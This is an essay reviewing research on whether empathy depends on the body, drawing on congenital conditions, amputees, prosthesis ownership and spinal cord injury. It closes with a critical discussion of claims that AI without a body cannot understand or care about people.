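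In 2011, Lisa Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues published a brain-imaging study of a woman born without arms or legs. Her motor areas responded when she watched actions she could do in another way, such as with her mouth. When she watched actions that were impossible for her, areas that people use to reason about other minds also became active. She seemed to simulate the actions her body could perform and to add explicit reasoning for those it couldn't. But a scan of one person can't show whether she needed either process to understand the actions.

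The study also included pictures of injuries. Gerrans quotes a review which says that seeing pain in a limb the viewer lacks activates only areas involved in emotional empathy, such as the anterior insula. The reviewers infer that people who have no sensory representation of a limb understand pain in it by reasoning. Gerrans thinks such reasoning can still cause distress, because the brain's emotional system can respond to beliefs as well as sensations. This is a reasonable explanation of how someone could be upset by an injury that could never happen to her, but activity in the insula is only weak evidence of distress.

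### What the missing experience leaves in place

Each group lacked one bodily capacity but still had many others, so these cases don't show that people can understand each other without using their bodies.

| Condition | Missing since birth | Still available |
|---|---|---|
| Congenital insensitivity to pain | Physical pain | Grief and other unpleasant feelings, and other people's accounts of pain |
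| Moebius syndrome | Most or all facial movement | Emotions, an expressive voice, and the sight of other people's faces |
| Congenital absence of arms | Most or all arm movement | Other body parts, and the sight of other people's arms |

Ostarek and Bottini make a similar point about actions. People know about throwing a ball from seeing it as well as from doing it, so someone who has never had arms could simulate the sight of a throw instead of the movement. This would still reuse a sensory process, though not a motor one. Experiments with people born without arms therefore count against a need for motor simulation, but not against every theory that says people understand others by reusing their own experience.

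One experience can also substitute for another. Blind people judge the meanings of words like "glimmer" and "blaze" much as sighted people do, perhaps by comparing them with changes in sound or touch, which can also be faint or intense, steady or flickering. In the same way, someone who has never felt pain may have some idea of it from grief or rejection, which are unpleasant and hard to ignore. If so, these emotions would have helped the patients in Danziger's experiments understand the unpleasantness of pain, but given them little help in judging how much a particular injury hurts. This would fit their results, though nobody has tested it directly.

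People with Moebius syndrome could have a more serious disadvantage if emotions depended on facial movement. Charles Darwin thought that expressing an emotion makes it stronger. In the best-known test, people found cartoons funnier when they held a pen between their teeth, which forces the mouth into something like a smile. Japee reports that 17 research groups failed to reproduce the result, though a later analysis of many studies found a small and variable effect. Facial paralysis is therefore unlikely to deprive people of most of their emotions, and they can compare what they see in others with what they feel.

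These findings bear most directly on the acquisition claim, that people need a body to learn to empathise. A narrow version says that people can understand a feeling or an action only if their own bodies have produced it. The findings count strongly against this as a general rule for cognitive empathy. A broader version says that learning to understand others requires some bodily experience, such as feeling good or bad, needing things and acting to get them. The findings don't count against this version, because everyone in these studies had such experience.

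The evidence is weaker for affect sharing. People who could not feel pain reported as much emotional empathy as others, but they must have shared a different unpleasant feeling, because they could not have shared the pain. Gerrans's account explains how that could happen in someone who already has emotions, but not how a system without emotions could acquire them by reasoning. As for empathic concern, none of these experiments tested whether participants would help the people whose pain or expressions they saw.

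The participants also learned from people whose bodies were different from theirs. A child who can't feel pain still has parents who warn her about the stove and friends who cry when they fall. Learning from them seems to help her more with understanding pain that someone describes or expresses than with judging for herself how painful an accident is. Researchers can look for the same difference in language models.

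People who lose a limb as adults are a different kind of test, because they had years of experience with the limb first. But neither they nor people with congenital conditions can show what happens without a body at all, because every living person still has one to regulate.

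## Does empathy change when a person's own body changes?

A carpenter who loses his right hand at forty still knows what it feels like to hit a thumb with a hammer, so the acquisition claim gives no reason to expect him to become worse at understanding other people's bruised thumbs. The use claim might give one. If he understands a blow to someone else's hand partly by simulating it each time with the processes that move and feel his own hand, losing the hand could weaken the simulation.

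However, embodied simulation reuses the brain's representation of the hand, and that representation could survive the accident. A prosthesis might even help preserve it, if he comes to feel the prosthesis is part of him. So it helps to know how people come to feel that a body part is theirs, and how much of that feeling remains after the limb is lost, before asking whether amputees empathise differently.

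### The rubber hand illusion

Body ownership is the sense that a limb or a whole body is one's own. The rubber hand illusion, which researchers have also used to study interoception, extends this sense to an artificial hand. In full, the procedure that Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen described in 1998 works like this:

1. A participant puts one hand out of sight and looks at a rubber hand in front of her.
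2. An experimenter strokes both hands at the same time and in the same place.
3. She sees each stroke on the rubber hand at the moment she feels it on her own.
4. She starts to feel that the rubber hand is hers and that the touch she feels is the one she sees.
5. When the experimenter asks where her hidden hand is, she often places it closer to the rubber hand than it really is.

About 75% of people with intact limbs come to feel that an artificial limb is theirs when it is stroked in time with their own, according to *Feeling (in)complete* (Bekrater-Bodmann and Ruttorf, 2026). The illusion weakens or disappears if the strokes are out of time, so seeing a lifelike hand is not usually enough to produce it.

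The participant's brain has to reconcile sight, touch and the sense of where her limbs are. She sees and feels each stroke at the same time, but her sense of position puts her hand some way from the rubber one. A long series of matching strokes is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the most likely interpretation is that she is seeing and feeling the same touch, and that the hand she sees is her own. Lisi, Fusaro and Aglioti (2024), in *Visual perspective and body ownership modulate vicarious pain and touch*, favour an account of this kind, in which ownership is a matter of probability rather than all or nothing. People can also feel strongly that they own a virtual body without any stroking, if it appears in the same place and posture as their real one.

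To produce the rubber hand illusion in an amputee, who has no real hand to hide, the experimenter strokes the stump in time with an artificial hand. Early studies found that this worked less often than the original illusion. It seemed to depend on referred sensations, in which a touch on the stump feels like a touch on a particular part of the missing limb. Only about one in six amputees have these. Researchers who scanned such amputees during the illusion saw activity in premotor and parietal areas, much as in people with both hands.

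### Phantom limbs

Most amputees still feel sensations that seem to come from the missing limb, which is called a phantom limb. These sensations are often painful, and the pain is hard to treat. Many amputees can also move a phantom hand at will, although those with worse chronic pain in it tend to have less control.

What amputees see can change what they feel in a phantom limb. In *Synaesthesia in phantom limbs induced with mirrors* (1996), researchers stood a mirror upright on a table so that the reflection of a patient's intact hand appeared where the phantom seemed to be. Six of the ten patients felt the phantom move when they moved the intact hand. Clinicians now use mirrors in a similar way to treat phantom pain.

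Phantom sensations suggest that the brain still represents a missing limb, and brain scans support this. The primary somatosensory cortex contains a map of the body, and researchers once thought that after an amputation the area for the face took over much of the area for the hand. *How Visual Body Perception Influences Somatosensory Plasticity* (Kuehn and Pleger, 2018) cites more recent evidence that the shift is smaller and that the map of the missing hand survives. It also describes evidence that the hand's former area responds to whichever limb an amputee now relies on most, so the area can keep its map of the hand while responding to another limb.

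Most such studies compare amputees with other people, so they can't show what the amputees' maps were like before amputation. Schone and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, scanned three adults before they lost an arm and for up to five years afterwards. They measured brain activity as each person moved their lips and their hand or, after amputation, their phantom hand. The maps of the hand and lips stayed much the same. Three people is a very small sample, but comparing each person with their earlier self is a much better test of whether the map changed.

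Amputation is a weaker test of embodied simulation than it first appears. If a carpenter who has lost a hand still winces when a colleague hits her thumb, he may be using a representation of his hand that survived the accident. Normal empathy after an amputation would show that people don't need the limb itself to empathize, but few simulation theorists have claimed that they do.

### Do prostheses come to feel like part of the body?

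In the largest survey, *Relationship of prosthesis ownership and phantom limb pain* (Bekrater-Bodmann, Reinhard and colleagues, 2021), 2,383 people who used an artificial arm or leg rated how much it felt like part of their body while they wore it, from 0 (foreign to the body) to 10 (merged with it). The median rating was 7. Almost 59% gave a rating above 5, and fewer than 7% felt no ownership of the limb.

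These figures probably overstate how positively amputees in general feel about prostheses. The researchers left out 636 people who had no prosthesis or had not used one in the previous four weeks, and some may have given up on a device that never felt right.

People who wore their prosthesis more often, had a longer stump or had lost the limb longer ago felt a stronger sense of ownership over it. Ownership was also higher for artificial legs than for arms, and for working artificial arms than for purely cosmetic ones. Using a prosthesis may make it feel like part of one's own body, but people who already feel that way may also choose to use it more.

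People who felt more strongly that the prosthesis was part of their body also tended to have less phantom pain. More than half of those with the highest ownership rating had none, compared with about a quarter of those with the lowest. The relationship remained after the researchers accounted for how often people wore the prosthesis. Ownership might reduce pain, or pain might make it harder to accept an artificial limb as one's own.

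A single question can't show what people mean when they say that a prosthesis is part of them. In *Perceptual correlates of successful body–prosthesis interaction in lower limb amputees*, Bekrater-Bodmann (2020) developed the Prosthesis Embodiment Scale with 118 people who used an artificial leg. People rate ten statements from −3 to +3. Six are about ownership and feeling physically whole, two about control, and two about whether the prosthesis seems to be in the right place and posture. About 86% of participants had a positive average rating.

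A positive average doesn't necessarily mean that the prosthesis feels like part of the person's body. Suppose a woman gives the highest rating to both statements about control and both about position, but mildly disagrees with all six about ownership and wholeness. Her average is still positive:

(2 × 3 + 2 × 3 + 6 × (−1)) / 10 = 0.6

Participants agreed more strongly that they could control the prosthesis (2.33 on average) than that they owned it (1.37). Bekrater-Bodmann also describes an earlier study of more than 200 amputees, which reported that only 29% embodied their prosthesis. That study relied mainly on whether people's phantom limb seemed to coincide with the prosthesis, but someone can feel ownership without having a phantom limb. Estimates of how common ownership is therefore depend heavily on how researchers ask about it.

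Bekrater-Bodmann and Ruttorf directly manipulated the feeling of owning a leg in 34 people who had lost one. Each participant lay in a scanner with both legs hidden and looked at an artificial leg in a mirror. The artificial leg was intact in some trials and ended in a stump in others, with a separate foot lying where an intact leg's foot would be. An experimenter brushed the participant's real stump and the artificial leg, either in time or out of time. The table gives the percentage of participants who afterwards tended to agree that they had felt physically complete, with two intact legs.

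| Artificial leg | Strokes in time | Strokes out of time |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 71% | 41% |
| Stump with a separate foot | 38% | 29% |

Neither seeing an intact leg nor feeling matching strokes had much effect alone. Most participants felt complete only when they had both. The experimenter avoided places on the stump where a touch felt like a touch on the phantom leg, so the illusion doesn't require these referred sensations, at least in people who have lost a leg. It also worked about as well on the stump as on the participants' remaining leg.

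Activity in the left superior parietal lobule, which helps combine information from different senses, followed the same pattern as the ratings. This evidence is weaker than the ratings because no such effect was significant across the whole brain, and the result appeared only when the researchers restricted the analysis to the region they had predicted.

All the participants already used a prosthesis regularly, but the artificial leg in the experiment was not their own. The results still suggest that the processes behind body ownership remain largely intact after a person loses a limb, and that an artificial limb can come to feel like part of the body. They don't show how amputees respond to other people.

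### Feeling other people's touch and pain in a phantom limb

If an amputee's brain still represents a missing hand, seeing someone touch another person's hand could activate that representation. *Sensations evoked in patients with amputation from watching an individual* (Ramachandran and Brang, 2009) describes sensations that amputees felt while watching another person being touched, and relates them to mirror neurons.

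When people with both hands see someone else's hand being touched, signals from their own skin show that nothing is touching them, which may help keep them from feeling the touch. The brain receives no such signals from a missing hand, so nothing contradicts the touch the person sees.

In one experiment, 28 amputees watched 67 videos of touch, and almost a third felt something in the missing limb. The sensations were stronger when the videos showed real bodies instead of dummies or objects. But the amputees nearly always felt them in the phantom limb or the stump, even when the video showed another part of the body being touched. If they had been simulating the touch they saw, a touch on a face should have produced a feeling in the face. It seems more likely that seeing touch makes the whole system for bodily sensation more active, and that people feel this activity where no signals from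 the skin contradict it.

Some amputees also feel phantom pain when they see or imagine someone else in pain. In *High incidence of 'synaesthesia for pain' in amputees* (Fitzgibbon, Enticott and colleagues, 2010), 16.2% of the 74 people who answered a survey said this happened to them. The participants had volunteered, and people with unusual experiences may have been more likely to do so. The figure is also no higher than Li and colleagues' estimate that up to a quarter of the general population feels others' pain. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the amputee survey asked only about phantom pain, but they provide little evidence that losing a limb makes people much more likely to feel others' pain.

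In *Ouch! my phantom leg jumps/hurts when you stab "my" virtual hand*, Giummarra, Fitzgibbon and colleagues (2010) studied a version of the rubber hand illusion in people who had lost an arm, and included people who had lost a leg for comparison. Participants looked in a mirror at a rubber or real hand that appeared to be in the place of their own hand or phantom hand. When the experimenters threatened this hand with a retractable knife, a mousetrap or a syringe, some of the leg amputees unexpectedly felt pain in their phantom leg, or felt it jump.

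These participants already tended to feel pain when they saw others in pain. Giummarra and colleagues suggest that the participants were unusually alert to threats and that seeing the knife set off an attempt to escape. Since the phantom leg could send no signal back that it had moved, the attempt may have continued as a cramp or pain. This explanation resembles Riečanský and Lamm's view that many bodily reactions to other people's pain come from a system that protects one's own body. It also explains why a threat to a hand would hurt a leg, which copying the observed sensation would not explain.

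### Are these amputees more empathic?

Giummarra and colleagues found no sign that people who feel others' pain are more empathic. They gave a questionnaire about emotional empathy to eight such people, seven of them amputees, and to 31 others. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

In a survey reported in *Perceptual abnormalities in amputees* (Goller, 2012), amputees who had begun to feel touch when they saw someone else being touched scored higher on empathy than other amputees. In an experiment with 67 videos, people who felt the touch also reported stronger emotional reactions to others on a questionnaire. Goller suggests that empathic people may be predisposed to these sensations, which appear only after they lose a limb.

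Losing a limb would then have changed what these people felt in their bodies, not how empathic they were. But nobody had measured their empathy before the amputation, so the new sensations could also have made them more empathic, or led them to describe themselves as more empathic. Baron-Cohen and colleagues found no link between mirror-touch synaesthesia and empathy in people with intact limbs, which is a reason to be cautious about the idea that the sensations increased empathy.

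For most amputees, the changes seem to be small. Goller recruited more than 100 through the National Health Service and, in one experiment, tested how they perceived apparent body movements. They showed much the same pattern as other people, but more weakly. Goller concludes that amputees overall have a "relatively intact mirror-system".

### Looking at someone whose body is different

When someone has lost a limb, the difference between bodies could affect an observer with an intact body too. *Why Peter Pan might never empathize with Captain Hook* describes experiments that used a matching effect. When a target appears on the hand of a person in a picture, observers start to respond sooner with their own hand than with their foot. They seem to match the other person's body to their own.

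The effect remained when a backpack hid the pictured person's hand, so observers did not need to see the hand to match it. The effect was disrupted when the person had no hand and the target appeared where the hand would have been. A prosthesis the size of a natural limb did not consistently restore it.

The title overstates the results. The experiments measured how quickly people responded to targets, not whether they understood or cared about anyone. An observer who fails to match a prosthetic hand to her own can still see that its owner is embarrassed or tired. At most, the results suggest that automatic bodily matching works less well between people whose bodies differ, so understanding across such differences may depend more on knowledge.

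### Changing ownership for a few minutes

Illusions let researchers change a person's sense of body ownership without an injury and compare that person's responses with and without the change. Lisi and colleagues reviewed 31 studies of this kind. Thirteen varied the angle from which people saw a body part, 11 used fake limbs or faces, and seven used whole virtual bodies. The studies were too different to combine their results statistically.

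People generally react more strongly when they see an injured hand from a first-person angle, though not on every measure. In one experiment, 20 people rated pictures of hands in painful situations as more painful from this angle, but in another, 21 people did not. In a virtual reality experiment, 24 people saw a syringe, a ball or a caressing hand reach either their own virtual hand or the hand of a figure opposite them. They reported more intense sensations and sweated more when the object or hand reached their own virtual hand, but did not find the experience more unpleasant.

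It is doubtful whether these stronger reactions are empathy. A hand seen from my own viewpoint looks like mine, so a needle going into it looks like a threat to me. Ownership illusions make the problem worse, because empathy requires distinguishing oneself from others, and the better the illusion works, the less the pain seems to be someone else's.

Even so, the illusions could show whether ownership affects how people judge pain. The table describes four experiments. The response over motor areas is a weakening of certain brain rhythms that normally weaken when people move or prepare to move.

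| What participants watched | Bodily or brain response | Pain ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A hammer hitting a virtual hand that felt more or less like their own | No difference | No difference |
| A needle entering a virtual hand | Stronger over motor areas in people who felt more ownership | Unrelated to ownership |
| Injections into a virtual leg, seen from their own viewpoint or from the side, sometimes with real pain | Less sweating from their own viewpoint, which also increased ownership | No difference |
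| Injections into another virtual person, while their own virtual hands had black or white skin | Stronger over motor areas for a black person's pain when their own virtual hands were black | No difference |

Ownership changed brain or bodily responses in three of the four experiments but did not change pain ratings in any of them. This resembles the pattern in people with congenital conditions, whose understanding was often intact even though their brain or bodily responses were unusual. Ownership did affect how people judged a different sensation in another experiment, where participants found gentle strokes on a rubber hand more pleasant to watch after the illusion had made the hand feel like theirs.

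The experiment with black and white virtual hands is the most relevant to empathy, because the pain was clearly someone else's. Among the 58 white participants, having black virtual hands seems to have increased the motor response to a black person's pain, perhaps because that person now seemed more like them. But the response could reflect attention or readiness to move, and participants did not rate the person's pain as any worse.

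In the hammer experiment, whether the virtual hand moved like the participant's affected reactions more than whether it felt like their own. Participants reacted more strongly to its pain, both in their ratings and physically, if it had copied their finger movements before the hammer fell than if it had not. Gallagher would expect something like this, because he thinks people understand others by interacting with them.

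Ownership and shared sensation also seem to be related in people who consciously feel others' pain. Some of them feel ownership of a rubber hand even when the strokes on it don't match the strokes on their own hand. In one study, this happened in people who feel the pain in the same part of the body as the person they are watching, but not in those whose pain is more general. A follow-up found that it happened only when the mismatched strokes had a predictable rhythm. These people may be more likely than others to assume that what they see and what they feel have the same cause. However, another study found no difference in how strongly people who feel others' pain experienced the rubber hand illusion.

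### Spinal cord injury

A spinal cord injury interrupts signals between the brain and the body below the injury. Someone with an injury at chest level may be unable to move or feel her legs, and an injury in the neck can affect the arms as well. Spinal cord injuries can also disturb the autonomic nervous system. If people share others' feelings partly through signals from their own bodies, a spinal cord injury should weaken affect sharing.

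Two small studies that tested this reached nearly opposite conclusions. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* (Galli, Sebastianelli and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 people who had complete spinal cord injuries at chest level with 15 people without injuries. *Cognitive and Emotional Empathy in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury* (Guadagni, Sarà and colleagues, 2019) compared two groups of 20. Both studies used the Interpersonal Reactivity Index.

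| | Galli and colleagues | Guadagni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Site of injury | Chest level in all 15 | Neck in 18 of 20 |
| Perspective-taking | Lower than in the comparison group | Higher than in the comparison group |
| Empathic concern | Lower | No reliable difference |
| Personal distress | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Chronic pain | All 15 patients | Not considered |

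The group with neck injuries reported the same empathic concern as other people and more perspective-taking. If missing bodily signals reduced empathy, this group should have been worse affected, because they had lost signals from more of the body. Guadagni and colleagues also found no link between injury severity and empathy, though 20 patients are too few to rule one out.

Pain could explain the difference. Every patient in Galli and colleagues' study had chronic pain, and the comparison group did not, so the study can't separate the effects of the injury from those of the pain. Patients who had found their pain more unpleasant over the previous eight months tended to have lower empathic concern (a correlation of −0.62), but pain in the past week was not reliably related to it. The researchers tested many correlations in only 15 people, so this one may be a coincidence, though people who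 have been in pain for months plausibly have less attention to give others. To separate the two effects, researchers would also need to test people with spinal injuries but no pain, and people with chronic pain but no injury.

Galli and colleagues also showed participants pictures of a needle or a cotton bud touching a hand, and asked them to say as quickly as possible whether each picture was painful. The patients took about 942 milliseconds to classify the painful pictures, while the comparison group took 790. The groups did not differ on the harmless pictures. Galli and colleagues interpret the patients' slower responses as a weaker empathic reaction.

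That interpretation is open to doubt. Participants in the study got about 96% of the answers right, so the patients clearly recognised the pain. Also, the pictures showed hands, which these patients could still move and feel normally. If the injury had weakened their simulation of the needle, one would expect the problem to appear with pictures of feet.

In Guadagni and colleagues' study, participants looked at photographs of people in pleasant, neutral and unpleasant scenes and rated how strong an emotion they felt about the person and how calm or aroused the picture made them. The patients' ratings did not differ reliably from the comparison group's for any kind of scene. The patients were worse only at recognising neutral scenes as neutral, getting 8.2 out of 20 right while the comparison group got 11.

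Guadagni and colleagues think that patients compensate for missing bodily signals by reasoning about other people's perspectives. The patients' higher perspective-taking scores fit this, but they are self-reported. Patients who rated themselves higher on perspective-taking and involvement with fictional characters were less accurate at judging the scenes (−0.54). If they were using a different strategy, it doesn't seem to have helped them on this task.

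Patients injured longer ago reported weaker emotions to pleasant scenes (−0.67). Guadagni and colleagues suggest that emotional empathy may fade with time. But they found no such relationship for unpleasant scenes, where one would most expect a loss of empathy to show. The time since injury ranged from one month to 42 years, and people injured decades apart may differ in many other ways.

Guadagni and colleagues also describe an earlier study of people with recent spinal injuries. These patients recognised other people's facial expressions as well as anyone else did, but had more trouble identifying their own emotions when they looked at scenes of anger and fear. On Goldman's account of simulation, this difficulty should also have made it harder for them to recognise others' emotions.

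### Comparing a hand and a foot

A better test would compare a body part that patients can feel with one they can't. Galli and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with paralysed legs, who could feel their hands but not their feet, watched painful and harmless events happen to a hand or a foot in virtual reality. Because each person responded to both, a general effect of illness or low mood could not easily explain a difference between their responses to the hand and the foot.

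The patients described the painful events much as other people did. But their facial muscles reacted less than other people's when they watched a needle enter a foot shown from their own viewpoint. Their reactions were not weaker when the needle entered a hand. Measures of autonomic activity did not differ between the groups, although *Spinal cord injury and emotional responses* (Caffini, Scandola and Moro), which seems to be an earlier account of the same work, reported a difference in skin conductance.

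This is some of the best evidence that a change in part of a person's body can change how they respond to pain in that part. It fits the idea that bodily signals contribute to a bodily reaction without being necessary for judging pain. But the effect appeared only from the viewpoint at which people see their own feet, so the patients may have reacted less because a needle in a foot they can't feel threatens them less, not because they shared less of another person's pain. Their facial reactions were also related to their own nerve pain, which complicates this result as well.

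### Measuring the same people before and after

None of these studies measured anyone's empathy both before and after an amputation, a spinal injury or the fitting of a prosthesis. Guadagni and colleagues recommend following patients over time, which would show whether empathy changes in the years after an injury, but not how empathic the patients were before it.

Researchers can rarely test people before an accident, but they can before a planned operation. Schone and colleagues managed to scan people's brains before they lost an arm, and an empathy test is much easier to arrange than a brain scan. Researchers could also test people before they are fitted with a prosthesis, since that date is known in advance too.

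Researchers could test amputees before they receive an artificial hand and again several months later, when some will feel that the hand is theirs and others will not. If ownership strengthens simulation, those who feel that the hand is theirs should react more strongly than before to injuries to other people's hands, but not to injuries to other people's feet. A change in their reactions to both would more likely come from better mood or less pain. Researchers would have to measure pain because people who feel that a prosthesis is part of them also tend to have less of it. They would also need to test separately how accurately people judge others' pain and whether they try to help, because the experiments on ownership give little reason to expect reactions, accuracy and helping to change together.

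## Why do some researchers say an AI without a body cannot understand others?

Everyone in the studies described so far had a living body, even if part of it was missing or no longer worked. Kadambi and colleagues discuss multimodal large language models, which process images and other media as well as text and have no body. The group includes Antonio Damasio, who links feelings to the regulation of the body, and Marco Iacoboni, who studies mirror neurons. *Neuron* published their paper in April 2026, according to *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world* (McNulty, 2026).

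### The argument from internal embodiment

Suppose a dinner guest asks, "Where is the salt?" because he wants someone to pass it. Kadambi and colleagues think a person who hears this draws on her sense of where her body is, how a hand fits around a salt shaker, what movement would get it across the table, and what the guest intends. They argue that a multimodal model does none of this because it has no model of its own body or of the world around it.

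These researchers argue that AI without a body lacks both the right kind of internal state and a way to relate that state to other people. Humans constantly sense and regulate the state of their own bodies. A typical multimodal model turns an image into numbers, feeds them to a language model and produces an answer, without tracking any condition that it has to maintain. Some models can criticise their own answers, but Kadambi and colleagues don't count this as monitoring an internal state, because the model only has to read what it has already written.

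Kadambi and colleagues think people interpret others through embodied simulation, mapping other people's actions onto the brain's model of their own body, and that something similar happens with touch and emotion. When someone reaches for a cup, her brain uses this model to convert the cup's position relative to her eyes into a position relative to her hand, and to predict how the reach will feel before any signals come back from her arm. A system with no model of its own body would have nothing to map other people onto.

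As evidence that this matters in practice, they showed models a picture of a person reduced to about a dozen dots at the joints. Google's Gemini 2.0 identified it as a constellation. Later models did better, but all three that the researchers tried made mistakes when the picture was turned 20 degrees. The newest of the three was current in October 2025.

This is weak evidence that the problem is the lack of a body. The later models improved without gaining one, and Kadambi and colleagues expect further training to fix such failures. UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body'* attributes people's success to a lifetime of bodily experience, but also reports that newborns, who have never walked, recognise these displays. The people born without arms are better evidence, since they recognised fewer arm actions from moving dots than other people did.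 But recognising a person in moving dots is very different from knowing how that person feels.

The salt example also combines the physical ability to pass the salt with the ability to recognise the guest's question as a request, which depends on knowing what people usually mean by such questions. Someone paralysed from the neck down still understands the request. Kadambi and colleagues could reply that this person's brain still represents a body, but they would need to show that the person uses this representation to understand the guest.

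### Four different claims

Other writers reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather argue in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (2021) that no technical advance could give medical AI genuine empathy. The psychologist Anat Perry argues in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023) that an AI's words lose much of their value once people know their source. The philosopher Brittney Currie argues in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT* (2026) that ChatGPT has no emotions, beliefs or values.

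Between them, these writers make four claims, and each needs a different premise.

| Claim | Premise it needs | Who argues for it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI cannot feel what the other person feels | Feelings require a body, or something else that AI lacks | Kadambi and colleagues; Montemayor and colleagues; Perry |
| The AI cannot model feelings accurately | An accurate model requires feelings or bodily states of one's own | Kadambi and colleagues; Currie, tentatively |
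| The AI will not care about the person | Caring requires motives that AI lacks, perhaps including needs of its own | Kadambi and colleagues; Montemayor and colleagues |
| The AI cannot give the person what human empathy gives | The benefit depends on who responds, not just on what they say | Montemayor and colleagues; Perry |

Montemayor and colleagues describe psychopathic patients as feeling no remorse despite being very good at working out what others feel. If that is right, someone can accurately work out what other people feel without caring about them.

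Which claim matters most depends on what the AI is for. Schaich Borg and Read describe systems that answer medical questions online and have to word their answers so that patients aren't too frightened or ashamed to ask again. A system might do that without feeling anything. But some researchers think patients in psychotherapy or treatment for a chronic illness benefit only if they sense that the person treating them has real feelings about their suffering.

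### Does understanding a feeling require having it?

A multimodal model can describe a cup of water, but Kadambi and colleagues say it can't know what thirst is like. They are right if feelings are partly an awareness of one's own body, but that premise is disputed. Kadambi told The Debrief for *The Body Gap* that an AI might be "sentient in some abstract sense" and still lack the bodily grounding of human understanding.

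In *Empathetic AI has more to do with psychopathy than emotional intelligence* (The Conversation), a philosopher says that empathy is genuine only if the empathiser feels what the other person's emotion is like. The panel that Quesque and colleagues polled took the same view. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* notes that health care usually applies a weaker standard, which is to understand a patient's feelings and communicate that understanding.

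Several critics accept that AI could meet the weaker standard. Montemayor and colleagues say it may be quite good at cognitive empathy. In *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (2024), Rubin, Arnon, Perry and colleagues expect AI to do well at recognising emotions and mention projections that it may soon match or surpass people. They object that it doesn't share those emotions or care about the person who has them.

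Currie is less willing to grant that an AI could understand others, and suggests that something that has never had an emotion might be unable to make sense of emotional concepts. But Currie's paper is mainly about whether people can empathise with ChatGPT, and Currie calls it an open empirical question whether chatbots can empathise with people. The patients who had never felt pain are only a partial test of Currie's suggestion, because they had felt other unpleasant emotions, while a language model may have felt nothing.

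Currie also argues that ChatGPT learns which words occur together but not how the things they refer to are connected. A model might link "funeral" with "grief", for example, without understanding either. This worry is reasonable, but it applies whether or not a system has a body, since a robot could also learn only associations and a system without a body could learn what causes what. Researchers can test whether a model has learned more than associations by describing situations in which the usual association is misleading, such as the funeral of a father whose son was afraid of him.

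Montemayor and colleagues offer a different argument, based on Wittgenstein. People don't work out that they are sad by noticing that their head is hanging. Similarly, the argument goes, they don't empathise by observing their own states and matching them to someone else's expression. Montemayor and colleagues say this is the only method available to AI. But a language model can infer that a patient is frightened from what he says and what is about to happen to him, without starting from its own case. Theory-theorists think people make the same kind of inference. The argument may be a bigger problem for Goldman's version of simulation, which involves introspection.

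### From human bodies to all possible minds

The claim that AI cannot model feelings accurately often rests on an argument like this:

1. People understand others by using representations of their own bodies.
2. An AI without a body has no such representations.
3. Therefore, an AI without a body cannot understand others.

Even if humans understand others through their bodies, it doesn't follow that an AI without a body can't understand others. The argument also needs the premise that there is no other way to understand them, which evidence about humans alone can't show. Gallese and Cuccio's argument against multiple realizability had the same gap. The claim about humans is also only partly true, since bodily processes seem to help in some conditions without being necessary.

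Kadambi and colleagues think an AI could use substitutes for a living body. UCLA Health reports that the internal states they have in mind would not need to copy human biology, and could track things like uncertainty, processing load and confidence. This makes their proposal more practical, but it weakens the link to understanding other people. A woman's own thirst can help her understand a guest's thirst because the two states are alike. Processing load is not much like thirst, so a system that mapped the guest's state onto it would learn little about him. Such signals might make an AI more cautious, which is one of the researchers' aims, without making it better at recognising what people feel. Simulated energy or temperature, which they also suggest, would be closer to human needs.

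A more modest version of the argument is easier to defend. Kadambi and colleagues think internal states would help models go beyond associations between words and handle unfamiliar situations as people do. If so, models without such states should do worst where people's writing provides little relevant information. Experiments can test that prediction, which could be true even if a body is not necessary.

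### How much can language convey?

The main reply to Kadambi and colleagues is that language models learn from text written by people who have bodies. People have written about thirst in novels, diaries, medical records and accounts of shipwrecks. From these, a system that has never been thirsty could learn that salty food causes thirst, that thirst makes people irritable and eventually confused, and that the first mouthful of water is better than the tenth.

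The psychologist Mark Thornton makes a similar point about comforting messages in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. He compares language models to a crowd that Francis Galton studied at a livestock fair in 1906, where hundreds of people guessed an animal's weight. The guesses varied widely, but their average was remarkably close to the true weight. Thornton thinks a model that draws on millions of human responses similarly loses the flaws of any one of them. "We are not getting AI empathy," he says. "We are getting a synthesis of human empathy."

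But averaging cancels errors only if they are independent. Observers tend to underestimate other people's pain, and if those who write about it do the same, a model could learn their bias. An average also describes people in general, while Montemayor and colleagues stress that empathy is about how *this* person feels in *this* situation. A model can use what someone says about himself, but, as Thornton notes, it has only the information that person gives it.

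Some bodily knowledge may hardly appear in text, because it is too obvious to mention or too hard to describe. The patients who had never felt pain seem to have lacked such knowledge when they watched the videos of accidents. But models can pick up more than a sentence states. "The egg was in the skillet" implies a cracked egg, not one in its shell, and Jones and Trott found in *Multimodal Language Models Show Evidence of Embodied Simulation* that multimodal models are sensitive to such implied shapes. This counts against the idea that these models only label and classify. It is less relevant to hunger or nausea, because an egg's shape, unlike these feelings, is visible in pictures.

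Kadambi answers the argument from language by saying that "simulation is not the same as experience". That is true, and it is a good reason to doubt that a language model can share someone's thirst. But it does not show that the model will misjudge who is thirsty or how thirsty they are. That would follow only if accurate judgements required information that experience provides and text lacks.

A midwife who has never given birth doesn't know what a contraction feels like, but after hundreds of births she may be better at telling when a woman is about to panic than someone who has given birth once. Experience can even mislead, since a woman whose own labour was easy may expect others to find it easy too. The midwife does have a body, and has probably been in pain and afraid, so she is not a perfect comparison for a language model. But her case shows that someone can judge an experience accurately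 in others without knowing what it is like.

### Would it care?

Kadambi and colleagues worry that AI without internal states could be "harmfully indifferent to others". In McNulty's article, Kadambi says that today's systems face no built-in consequences, whereas living things have to stay stable and estimate risks to survive. *Why care resists coding* describes care as an embodied practice that depends on mutual vulnerability. An AI lacks a nurse's knowledge that she, like her patient, could be burnt.

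These arguments depend on the premise that only something with a stake in its own condition can care about anyone else's. Psychopathic people get hungry, feel pain and can die, yet they care little about others, so having such a stake is not enough, though it may still be necessary.

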